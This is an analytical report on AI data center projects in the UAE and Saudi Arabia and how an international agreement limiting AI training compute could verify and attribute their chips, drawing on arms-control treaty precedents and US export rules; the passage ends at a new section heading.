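# AI Data Centers in the Gulf and the Verification of International AI Agreements

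## What computing is being built in the Gulf, and what would an AI agreement need to check?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) data centers outside the United States. Both have cheap energy and large sovereign wealth funds, but they depend on American companies, chiefly Nvidia, for advanced AI chips. American companies will also run or rent much of the finished capacity. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI systems, but none is in force as of December 2026. Such an agreement would have to cover the Gulf sites, because a limit that applied only in the United States and China would leave very large clusters of chips outside the rules. It is not obvious whether putting these data centers in the Gulf makes an agreement harder or easier to verify.

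*Compute* means either the processing capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation done with them. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a chip. *Training* creates or improves an AI model, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Inference* is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can usually do both. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity. Data center developers describe their projects by electrical power instead. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

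### The UAE-US AI Campus and Stargate UAE

People often confuse two names for the Emirati project, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out. The UAE-US AI Campus is the master plan for up to 5 GW of data centers on about 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster within that plan, and its first 200 MW are the part closest to completion. For example, in January 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said that Stargate would cost more than $30 billion, and Cabral, in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, described it as a 5 GW project. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the 1 GW cluster alone at $30 billion.

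The National estimates that at full load the campus's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the data centers now in the UAE combined, and the full campus would raise national electricity consumption by a quarter.

For verification, the number of chips matters more than the power. The first 200 MW should hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. This is plausible because Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, expects to run about 6,000 chips of the same generation on 14 MW, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). At that ratio, 200 MW would power about 86,000 chips. Each chip of this generation is roughly two and a half times as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so the first 200 MW would equal roughly 250,000 H100s.

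An inspector at Stargate UAE would have to deal with several parties. The *host state*, meaning the state where the data center stands, is the UAE. The Abu Dhabi company G42 leads the campus project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 unit, is developing the cluster, and ALEC, a contractor owned by the Dubai government, is building the first 200 MW. The *operator*, meaning the company that runs a data center day to day, may not be its owner or main user. The partners named OpenAI and Oracle as operators when they announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. The public statements are less clear about who will hold legal title to the chips.

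The arrangement makes Stargate UAE a *US-operated site*, a data center outside the United States that an American company runs. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* cites people who say Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American investors. The owner's nationality could therefore change without the buildings or chips moving.

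It is less clear who will use the computing. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the cluster as capacity for the region within 2,000 miles, which holds up to half the world's population. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that it could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, instead stresses American partners, who he says in The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026) are coming to the country for compute because it can deliver now. Domestic demand is also growing. In November 2026, Abu Dhabi's national oil company agreed to use OpenAI's models on computing infrastructure in the UAE, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, which does not tie the work to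 Stargate. Most of these uses are inference, but nothing about the hardware would stop an operator from training models on it.

The other 4 GW of the campus have no confirmed users. In October 2025, G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi spoke of deep discussions with other American hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. A year later, everything beyond Stargate's 1 GW was still only planned. After Iranian attacks on the UAE in 2026, officials began to consider spreading this remaining capacity across a network of sites instead of building it on one campus.

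### Is the first phase running?

Press reports use "capacity" for computing at four different stages. Announced capacity is planned. Licensed capacity has the US government's permission to receive American chips. Delivered capacity is chips that have reached the country, and operating capacity is chips that are running. An agreement would mostly concern delivered and operating capacity.

Announced capacity in the UAE is 5 GW. Megawatts are no longer a useful measure of licensed capacity. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department exempted eight American companies from individual licenses for advanced chips in the UAE, and pre-approved G42 and its affiliate Core42 for 270 days, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. The eight include OpenAI and Oracle. Stargate UAE is now limited more by construction and chip supply than by permission, at least until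 G42's approval comes up for renewal in about April 2027.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that the first 200 MW would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He did not say how many chips the batch contained.

Reports give only expected dates for when Stargate UAE will begin operating. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported in October 2025 that G42 promised the first 200 MW in 2026 and the whole gigawatt within three years. The Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala then expected the first phase in the third quarter of 2026. Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reported that by February 2026 the building structures were up and the mechanical and electrical works were well under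 way. In June, Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that officials put the first phase at 500 MW and promised it before the end of the year. Reuters in September and The National in late October both gave the figure as 200 MW again and described it as still to come, and The National added that it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

The third-quarter date appears to have slipped, and as of December 2026 there is no public confirmation that the first phase is running. Part of it may be, since operators often switch on a large cluster hall by hall and have no duty to announce it. Outsiders cannot tell whether even one of the world's most publicized data centers is running, which suggests that press releases would be of limited use as evidence under an agreement.

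### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Its announced capacity targets rival those of the UAE: 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM. Its current projects are much smaller. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Humain and the infrastructure company DataVolt began building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. That site should start operating in phases from the last quarter of 2027. A second 100 MW facility, in Riyadh, had only reached the tender stage in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Together the two come to about an eighth of the 2027 target, so Humain would soon need much more capacity from other sites to meet it.

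In October 2026 Humain also announced up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems, about 27,000 chips. The first 14 MW should arrive from the end of 2026 and the remaining 70 MW from mid-2027. The plan depends on US export approvals, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), so the systems count as announced, not delivered. By September 2026 Humain was already running a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips and a separate system on chips from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, which doesn't give the capacity of either in megawatts.

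Roles are divided differently at Oxagon than at Stargate UAE. Under current plans, the Saudi company DataVolt will both own and operate the Oxagon data center, so it would not be a US-operated site. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that the data center's first customer, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW and expects to install Nvidia systems there for clients around the world. Humain has also set aside 50 MW of its new Nvidia systems for an unnamed American client, which would be a large user of Saudi capacity but not necessarily the operator.

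### What an agreement might require

Three kinds of rules matter here, and checking them requires very different amounts of knowledge about a site. An *inventory* is a declared list of AI chips with their owners and locations. It restricts nothing by itself, and a state could check much of it without learning what any chip computes. A *training cap* forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. Checking a cap requires knowing what the chips are doing and for how long. A *pause* is a temporary halt to training new frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Data centers could keep serving existing models to users during a pause, so activity at a site would not show whether the pause was being followed.

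Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine elements of all three. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a likely cause of human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Their draft imagines a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China, with other states joining over time. Its rules on compute are as follows:

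- The coalition prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the coalition's approval, and the coalition monitors them.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither approval nor monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

The upper threshold is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download. A cap below that level would in practice pause frontier development, and the drafters think the pause might have to last for decades. They argue that the cap should be low because nobody knows at what scale of training dangerous capabilities appear, and a threshold set too high could not be corrected afterward. They concede substantial drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial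 AI capabilities, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspections leak sensitive information. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller would probably choose a higher cap, but it would need much the same kind of checks.

Some arithmetic shows how the thresholds relate to the Gulf sites. For their cost estimates Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format. On that assumption an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 16 of them about 1.6 × 10^16. The time that a group of chips needs for a training run is simply the size of the run divided by this speed:

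- 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about 625,000 seconds, or a week.
- 16 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 62.5 million seconds, or two years.
- 250,000 H100-equivalents, the rough size of Stargate UAE's first phase, reach 10^24 FLOP in about 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour.

The last figure is a best case because it assumes that every chip works on one run and that communication between chips causes no slowdown. Even if the real speed were ten times lower, the site could complete a prohibited run within a day, so an inspector who came once a month would learn very little. This helps explain why the draft gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips at first, in the hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips can later do some of this work.

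The thresholds would also become outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability has historically fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years and fall below the monitored range. The draft therefore allows the parties to revise the thresholds and restricts research into better training methods. These restrictions concern people more than buildings, so they would need separate means of verification, such as interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

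Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose reaching it in stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building. An inventory without a cap would fit an early stage, and it could matter in the Gulf well before anyone agreed on a FLOP limit.

### The four verification tasks

The draft agreement would use supply chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find chips. A state can do some of this alone through *national technical means*, its own remote monitoring by satellites and signals intelligence. Other methods need cooperation, especially the *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. The largest Gulf sites are easy to find because their developers advertise them, but small groups of chips are harder. A standard Nvidia B300 server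 would fit in an ordinary office building, and its eight chips amount to about 20 H100-equivalents, above the draft's limit of 16. Humain and AMD market a turnkey system called "AI in a Box" to Saudi companies, and enforcing so low a limit would require establishing how many H100-equivalents each box contains.

Power consumption gives only a rough count of the chips in a data center. Humain's figures imply about 2.3 kilowatts for each B300 chip and about 3.3 kilowatts for each chip of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. A 200 MW building could therefore hold some 86,000 of the older chips or 60,000 of the newer, faster ones. Humain also uses chips from AMD and Qualcomm, which an inspector would have to convert into H100-equivalents using a formula the parties had agreed on. Even small percentage errors matter because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the danger comes from the absolute number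 of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Losing track of one percent of the chips in Stargate UAE's first phase would mean 1,000 missing chips, or about 150 times the amount the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

**Establishing what the chips do.** *Workload verification* means checking what calculations a group of chips has performed. In the draft, it starts with distinguishing inference on existing models from training new ones. For permitted training, inspectors would also have to confirm how large the run was and that the developer used only approved methods. A cap or a pause requires workload verification, but an inventory does not. It is the most intrusive of the four tasks because the chips at a Gulf site may be processing the data of an oil company, a ministry or a foreign cloud provider's customers during the inspection.

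**Confirming that nothing is hidden.** A declaration can be accurate about every site it lists and still leave one out. In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks all of a state's declared nuclear material under a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*. If the state also has an *Additional Protocol*, it gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that the agency can look for undeclared activity. No equivalent body exists for AI chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations could fill the gap, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. In the Gulf, a third government would be involved, since China might want the assurance and an American operator might have the records, but the UAE or Saudi Arabia would control access to the site.

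### Two opposed intuitions

Verifying AI computing in the Gulf looks easy compared with searching for it inside a large, secretive state that makes its own chips. The Gulf build-out concentrates chips in a few buildings too large to hide, in states that cannot make advanced chips themselves. The vast majority of the chips come from US companies, and the US government already decides who may receive them. It could practice *supplier conditionality*, which means allowing sales only to buyers who accept stated duties, such as inspection. At US-operated sites, American companies would also know in detail what the chips were doing.

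Gulf data centers could also make an agreement harder to verify. Every jurisdiction that hosts advanced chips adds a government whose consent inspectors need and laws on what they may see and take away. It also adds territory where someone could put an undeclared site. If the UAE does disperse its campus, the assumption that the chips are in a few huge buildings becomes weaker. Another risk is *leakage*, the movement of restricted activity to places or actors that the rules do not cover. A company that could not train above the cap at home might rent the capacity in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and if the host state had not joined the agreement, inspectors would have no right to visit the site.

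## Which state should a Gulf data center count against?

States declare AI chips, and more than one state could be the right one to declare the chips in a Gulf data center. At Stargate UAE, for instance, the land and the developer are Emirati, the planned operators are American, and the users could come from almost anywhere. An agreement would need an accounting rule that assigns the chips to a state based on one or more of these connections.

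How much the choice matters depends on the kind of agreement. In an inventory, it only determines which state reports each data center. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose apply to individual training runs and clusters of chips, so a run above the cap would break the agreement whichever state it belonged to, and attribution would determine which government had to answer for it. The choice would matter much more if an agreement capped each state's total compute or fixed a ratio between the United States and China, because the same data center could put one state over its limit but leave another comfortably under, depending on which state it counted against.

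### Four ways to assign a chip to a state

The simplest rule is territorial and counts each chip against the state where it is located. A chip is in only one place at a time, and an inspector can visit it. In the Gulf, the United States would gain most from this rule, because every chip that an American company installs in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas would lower the American total. The UAE would carry a very large total for computing that it mostly does not control. Companies could evade the rule by building in a state that has a loose limit or has not joined the agreement, and using the chips remotely from their home country. The rule would also count Gulf-run data centers in the United States as American. G42's cloud unit, Core42, runs a 10 MW data center in Fort Worth and a 70 MW campus in upstate New York, according to Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The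 Middle East*. Those sites could power about 34,000 B300 chips at Humain's ratio of chips to power.

Under an ownership rule, a chip counts against the home state of the company that holds legal title to it. This favors the host state, which can have a large data center industry while few chips count against it. The rule requires a definition of a company's nationality, which could depend on where the company is registered, its headquarters or its ultimate parent. Owners could change which state a chip counts against through a sale, a lease or a new holding company. G42's reported plan to become an American company would move all the chips it owns to the US total at once.

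An operator rule would count a data center against the state where the company that runs it is headquartered. Its main advantage is that the operator has the logs, the customer accounts and the staff on site, so the state that answers for the chips would be the one best placed to get information about them. But "the operator" is often several companies. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, acknowledged in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, manage digital access to them and use them. A data center's operator is also easier to change than its owner, because a management contract is easier to rewrite than a title deed.

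The fourth possibility is to count chips against the home state of the user who trains a model on them. This comes closest to the purpose of a training cap, since the user, not the chips' owner, ends up with the model. It favors host states and owners alike, because chips rented to foreign users don't count toward their totals. It is also the hardest rule to check, because users can change within hours, rent through a reseller or a shell company, and split one job among several accounts. How the rule would apply to inference is unclear. If OpenAI serves Emirati customers from Abu Dhabi, both OpenAI and the customers are users in some sense.

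An agreement could also apply the rules together, so that a chip counts against every state with any of the four links to it. A state could then no longer remove a chip from its count by changing one contract, but the national totals would add up to more chips than exist.

### The May 2025 plan under each rule

*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the Trump administration was considering a deal for 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year through 2027. One fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), the deal might last until 2030. The plan was still under negotiation, so the figures don't show how many chips have arrived, but they are round numbers that make a convenient test.

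This example assumes that all of one year's chips are in the UAE and that each company owns, operates and uses its own share. It then changes one thing at a time. The table gives the totals in thousands of chips, with the UAE first and the United States second.

| Rule | Plan as reported | American company rents 50,000 chips from G42 | Emirati agency rents 50,000 chips from an American company | G42 becomes an American company |
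|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 500 / 0 | 500 / 0 | 500 / 0 | 500 / 0 |
| Owner | 100 / 400 | 100 / 400 | 100 / 400 | 0 / 500 |
| Operator | 100 / 400 | 100 / 400 | 100 / 400 | 0 / 500 |
| User | 100 / 400 | 50 / 450 | 150 / 350 | 0 / 500 |
| Any link | 500 / 400 | 500 / 450 | 500 / 400 | 500 / 500 |

The American total for each year of deliveries ranges from zero to 500,000 chips, depending only on the counting rule. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is a difference of 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or five times the first phase of Stargate UAE.

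Renting changes only the user total and, in one direction, the combined total. When an American company rents from G42, the United States gains the use of 50,000 chips that still count toward the Emirati total under the territorial, ownership and operator rules. When an Emirati agency rents from an American company, the combined rule still counts the chips toward the American total as well, because the owner and operator have not changed. That seems right if the aim is to hold the American company responsible for what its tenants do, but it would look unfair to Washington if the total counted toward a ceiling.

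The ownership and operator rules give the same numbers here only because of the assumption that companies run the chips they own. If Oracle ran G42's 100,000 chips under contract, the operator rule would count all 500,000 against the United States, while the ownership rule would still count 400,000. The ownership count also depends on the form of the deal. Patel and colleagues describe the 500,000 chips as an import quota for G42, which would keep a fifth and pass on the rest. If G42 leased out those 400,000 chips instead of selling them, the ownership rule would count all 500,000 against the UAE, although the same American engineers would still run the leased chips.

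The choice of unit can matter nearly as much as the rule, because a ledger that recorded only the number of chips would not show differences in their computing power. Hawkins and colleagues' sources estimated that G42's share over the life of the deal was equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. A fifth of the deliveries over three years is 300,000 chips, so the sources must have counted each chip as 3.3 to 5 H100s, well above the 2.5 for the GB300. Perhaps they expected faster chips in the later years.

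User totals can also miss a large training run that lasts only a few hours. Suppose the American tenant rents its 50,000 chips from G42 for a single afternoon. At half their peak speed, the chips could reach the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft in about two and a quarter hours. Averaged over a year, that much use comes to about 13 chips. A user's share of a data center is therefore a poor guide to whether the user has broken a training cap, and the parties would have to record the FLOP used in each training run.

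### Territory, jurisdiction and control in existing treaties

Arms control negotiators have dealt with foreign-owned equipment before, and they have rarely relied on a single link between a state and the equipment. The IAEA's 1972 model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, covers nuclear material in all peaceful activities of a state "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". Ownership is not one of these criteria, so a foreign utility's uranium in a state's enrichment plant falls under that state's safeguards agreement.

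Under the same document, when nuclear material is shipped from one state to another, responsibility for it passes to the importing state at a point the two agree on, and no later than its arrival. A state does not become responsible merely because a shipment crosses its territory. A chip agreement could copy this rule almost word for word for hardware shipped from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. The rule would not help with remote use, where computing capacity passes to another user without a shipment that customs officers could observe.

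An agreement that borrowed the words "jurisdiction" and "control" from INFCIRC/153 would need to define them to avoid a dispute over which state a Gulf data center counts against. A data center that the US military ran abroad would plausibly be under American control. Oracle's commercial data center in Abu Dhabi is controlled by Oracle rather than the US government, so on an ordinary reading it would count against the UAE. But the US government claims authority over what happens to American chips after export, so a Chinese lawyer could argue that the chips remain under American jurisdiction.

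The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bases duties on ownership. Each party must declare the chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" as well as those "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". It must also report weapons on its territory that another state owns and keeps in a place under that other state's jurisdiction or control. Two governments can therefore have duties over one stockpile, and neither can avoid reporting it by pointing to the other. The rule for the civilian chemical industry is simpler. A party declares the relevant plants on its territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. Commercial data centers resemble chemical plants more than weapons depots, which is an argument for giving the host state the main duty.

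Unlike those two treaties, the Adapted Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had to divide a permitted quantity among states. The original 1990 treaty limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons by military bloc. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, the treaty's 30 parties signed the adapted version in 1999. It gave each state a *national ceiling* on its own equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each state with land in that area also had a *territorial ceiling* on the ground equipment on its land, whichever party owned it. An American tank in Germany would have counted against the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. The United States had no territorial ceiling because it had no territory in Europe.

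In the worked example, the UAE would have a territorial total of 500,000 and a national total of 100,000, and the other 400,000 would count toward the United States' national total. The United States could not hide capacity in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE could not accept unlimited foreign chips by saying they belonged to someone else. The territorial ceilings left out combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which can fly to another country within an hour. Rented compute can shift between countries even faster, so this design would work much better for counting owned hardware than for counting use.

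The adapted treaty never entered into force. All the parties had to ratify it, and NATO members would not do so until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. The failure stemmed from a dispute over forces on other states' territory and had little to do with the two ceilings. An AI agreement that set territorial limits would also have to settle whose consent a foreign-run site needs.

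### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest anyone has come to applying both kinds of limit to AI chips is an American export regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025. It let chips flow freely to 18 close allies. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in a second tier with limits, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. A company's allowance depended on where it had its headquarters and where it wanted to put the chips. The main limits, from the rule's text and White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), were:

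- An approved company from the United States or a close ally could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside that group of countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside it.
- An approved American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.
- An approved company from elsewhere, such as G42, could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.
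- Buyers without approved status shared a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips per country, or 100,000 if their government signed an arrangement with Washington.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's published text, the percentages applied to chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. The rule's unit was *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the country cap as 790 million TPP, or 15,800 for each of the 50,000 chips, which is about the rating of one H100.

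The rule avoided double counting by keeping company and country allowances separate. Chips that a company without approved status bought under a license counted against the host country's cap. Once the company had that status, its purchases counted only against its own allowance.

The May 2025 plan would not have fitted within the limits. The American companies would have needed at least 5.7 million chips of the same speed worldwide to keep one year's deliveries of 400,000 chips to the UAE within 7 percent of their computing power, and 17 million for three years' deliveries. G42's 100,000 chips a year, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, come to 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is five times the basic country cap. G42's total would have been within the 320,000 allowed for an approved company in the first year but not in the second, and G42 could only have had that status if the UAE had signed an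 arrangement with Washington.

Because the percentages counted owned chips, an American company that rented 50,000 chips from G42 would have used none of its 7 percent. A separate limit on training covered part of this gap. Without permission, an approved company could not train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and its close allies, or rent out computing for such training to a company headquartered outside those countries. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, was exempt up to 25 percent of the original training operations. Renting for inference was unrestricted. An Emirati agency could therefore have rented American chips in Abu Dhabi to run a model, but not to train a frontier one without permission.

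None of this was ever tried. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Many accounts date the rescission to that announcement, but in May 2026 GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still formally in place. The formal rescission came only in November 2026. There is therefore no record of how companies would have gamed the percentages. They could have tried by buying more chips at home, since the 7 percent was a share and a larger total would have let them place more in the Gulf.

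The replacement rule depends on who uses the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a worldwide license requirement for chips going to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s. The threshold applies across linked sites, so splitting a job between buildings does not avoid it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule extends beyond the direct customer to anyone who trains models for a restricted company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their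 use changes. Before this rule, the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

In the same text, the department now reads an older control on chips "for" a Chinese company to include cases where the company uses more than half of a data center's computing. Defining a user by majority share would miss a tenant with 49 percent of Stargate UAE's first phase, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. An absolute threshold, such as 12 million TPP, would catch it.

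American licensing for the Gulf has drawn on all four links in little more than a year. The first large permits for the UAE covered chips that American companies would operate and left out G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain as recipients. In July 2026 the department moved the UAE as a destination into a more favorable country group, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The November 2026 rule added the remote user. The department presumably has much of the data that any of the accounting rules would need, but it has not shown a settled view on which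 link should count.

### Data embassies

A territorial rule assumes that the host state's law applies inside the data center, but some governments have begun to make exceptions. A *data embassy* is a data center, or part of one, where a foreign state's law governs the data and sometimes the premises. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable, much like those of an embassy. Bahrain extended a version of the idea to business with a 2018 law that keeps foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centers subject to the law of the customer's home state.

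Saudi Arabia has proposed going further. In April 2025 its communications regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow three arrangements. In a *private hub*, a foreign government would have exclusive use of a data center, under its own law and a treaty with the kingdom. In an *extended hub*, a company would run the data center under an agreement with the kingdom, and a foreign state's law would apply to it. In a *virtual hub*, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state. The last clearly documented step was the close of the consultation in May 2025, so the draft should not be treated as law in force.

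A virtual hub concerns the customer's content, so under an AI agreement Saudi Arabia could still count the chips but might not be able to obtain records of what they had computed. A private hub could put the whole building beyond ordinary Saudi authority. Riyadh could then tell inspectors that foreign law barred it from helping, and the guest state could reply that the building was not on its territory. Wording like that of INFCIRC/153, which joins territory and jurisdiction with "or", would limit this evasion. The chips would be within Saudi territory and under the guest state's jurisdiction, so both states would have to account for them. An agreement that used only one of the two terms would leave a gap, which would be worse if the guest state had not joined.

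Most data embassy laws are meant to protect customers from the host state's courts and police, and their drafters were not thinking about chip inventories. An AI agreement could easily include a clause saying that no data embassy arrangement reduces either state's duty to declare. Whether both states would also have to consent to an inspection is a separate question.

### Would a joint duty to declare close the gaps?

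A natural compromise is to require declarations from both the host state and the operator's state. For Stargate UAE, the UAE would declare the chips as located on its territory, and the United States would declare them as operated by OpenAI and Oracle. Both states would list the chips or servers by serial number, and an international secretariat would compare the two lists. The IAEA similarly matches one state's report of a nuclear export with another's report of the import. The arrangement would still work if G42's nationality changed, since the host state would stay the same.

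The AI Diffusion Rule offers a usable template for reporting. It would have required approved companies to report twice a year on the types and numbers of chips at each foreign facility, including chips not yet installed and any they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. They would also have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Commercial operators of this size need these records anyway.

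Two matching lists are better evidence than one only if they come from different sources. If Oracle sends the same spreadsheet to Abu Dhabi and Washington, their declarations will match even where the spreadsheet is wrong or incomplete. The UAE would have to build its list from customs records, electricity data and its own visits, and the United States could check the operator's list against Nvidia's sales records. These checks would catch an operator that hid chips from both governments, but not two governments that agreed to leave something out, which is probably the case that would worry China most.

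The duty would also produce only one list wherever the host and the operator have the same nationality. At Oxagon, where DataVolt is to be both owner and operator, only Saudi Arabia would declare. If the Dutch company Nebius keeps title to the systems it plans to install there, which could hold about 21,000 B300 chips, extending the duty to the owner's state would add a second list from the Netherlands. That would not help with the 50 MW of Humain's own systems for an unnamed American client, because the host, owner and operator are all Saudi. Only a rule based on the user would reach the United States. The states of large tenants would therefore need a duty as well, above a threshold similar to the American rule's 750 H100s, and declarations for training runs should give the FLOP as well as the number of chips. Short rentals through intermediaries would remain the weakest point.

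If either the host state or the operator's home state has not joined the agreement, there is no second declaration to compare with the other state's. A member whose company operates a data center in a non-member state could still declare that site. This is better than no declaration, and it is a good reason to place a duty to declare on the operator's home state. If a company from a non-member state operates in a member's territory, only the host would declare the site.

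Double counting is the easiest of these problems to solve. Nine countries with civil plutonium programs, among them the United States, China and Japan, already avoid it in the annual figures they send to the IAEA under guidelines agreed in 1997. Each state reports the separated plutonium on its own territory and notes how much of it belongs to foreign owners. It lists what it holds in other countries outside its main total, so the same plutonium isn't counted twice. The separate listing matters a good deal for Japan, which had about 36 of its 45 tonnes in Britain and France at the end of 2022.

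For the May 2025 plan, the UAE would report 500,000 chips on its territory, 400,000 of them foreign-owned. The United States would report 400,000 chips in the UAE, separate from its domestic total. Under the combined rule, these reports total 900,000 chips, which falls to 500,000 once the secretariat removes the 400,000 duplicate serial numbers. World totals should use only the territorial figures, because each installed chip is in one place, while owners, operators and users can overlap. If 1 percent of the American-owned chips failed to match between the two lists, the secretariat would have to trace 4,000 chips, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Some would be in repair or transit, so the parties would need a deadline for explaining discrepancies before treating them as violations.

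If the agreement set ceilings, the parties would also have to decide whether a chip could count against more than one. If they set both national and territorial ceilings, as in the adapted European treaty, the 400,000 American-owned chips should count against both, and removing the overlap would defeat the purpose. If they wanted each chip to count against only one state's ceiling, they would have to choose which link determines the state. Territory is the easiest to verify, but counting by territory alone would let American companies expand in the Gulf without raising the American total. A ratio between the United States and China would therefore have to be based on ultimate ownership and include leased capacity, with the UAE's territorial declaration as a check on the American figure.

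## What can satellites and public records show about a Gulf campus?

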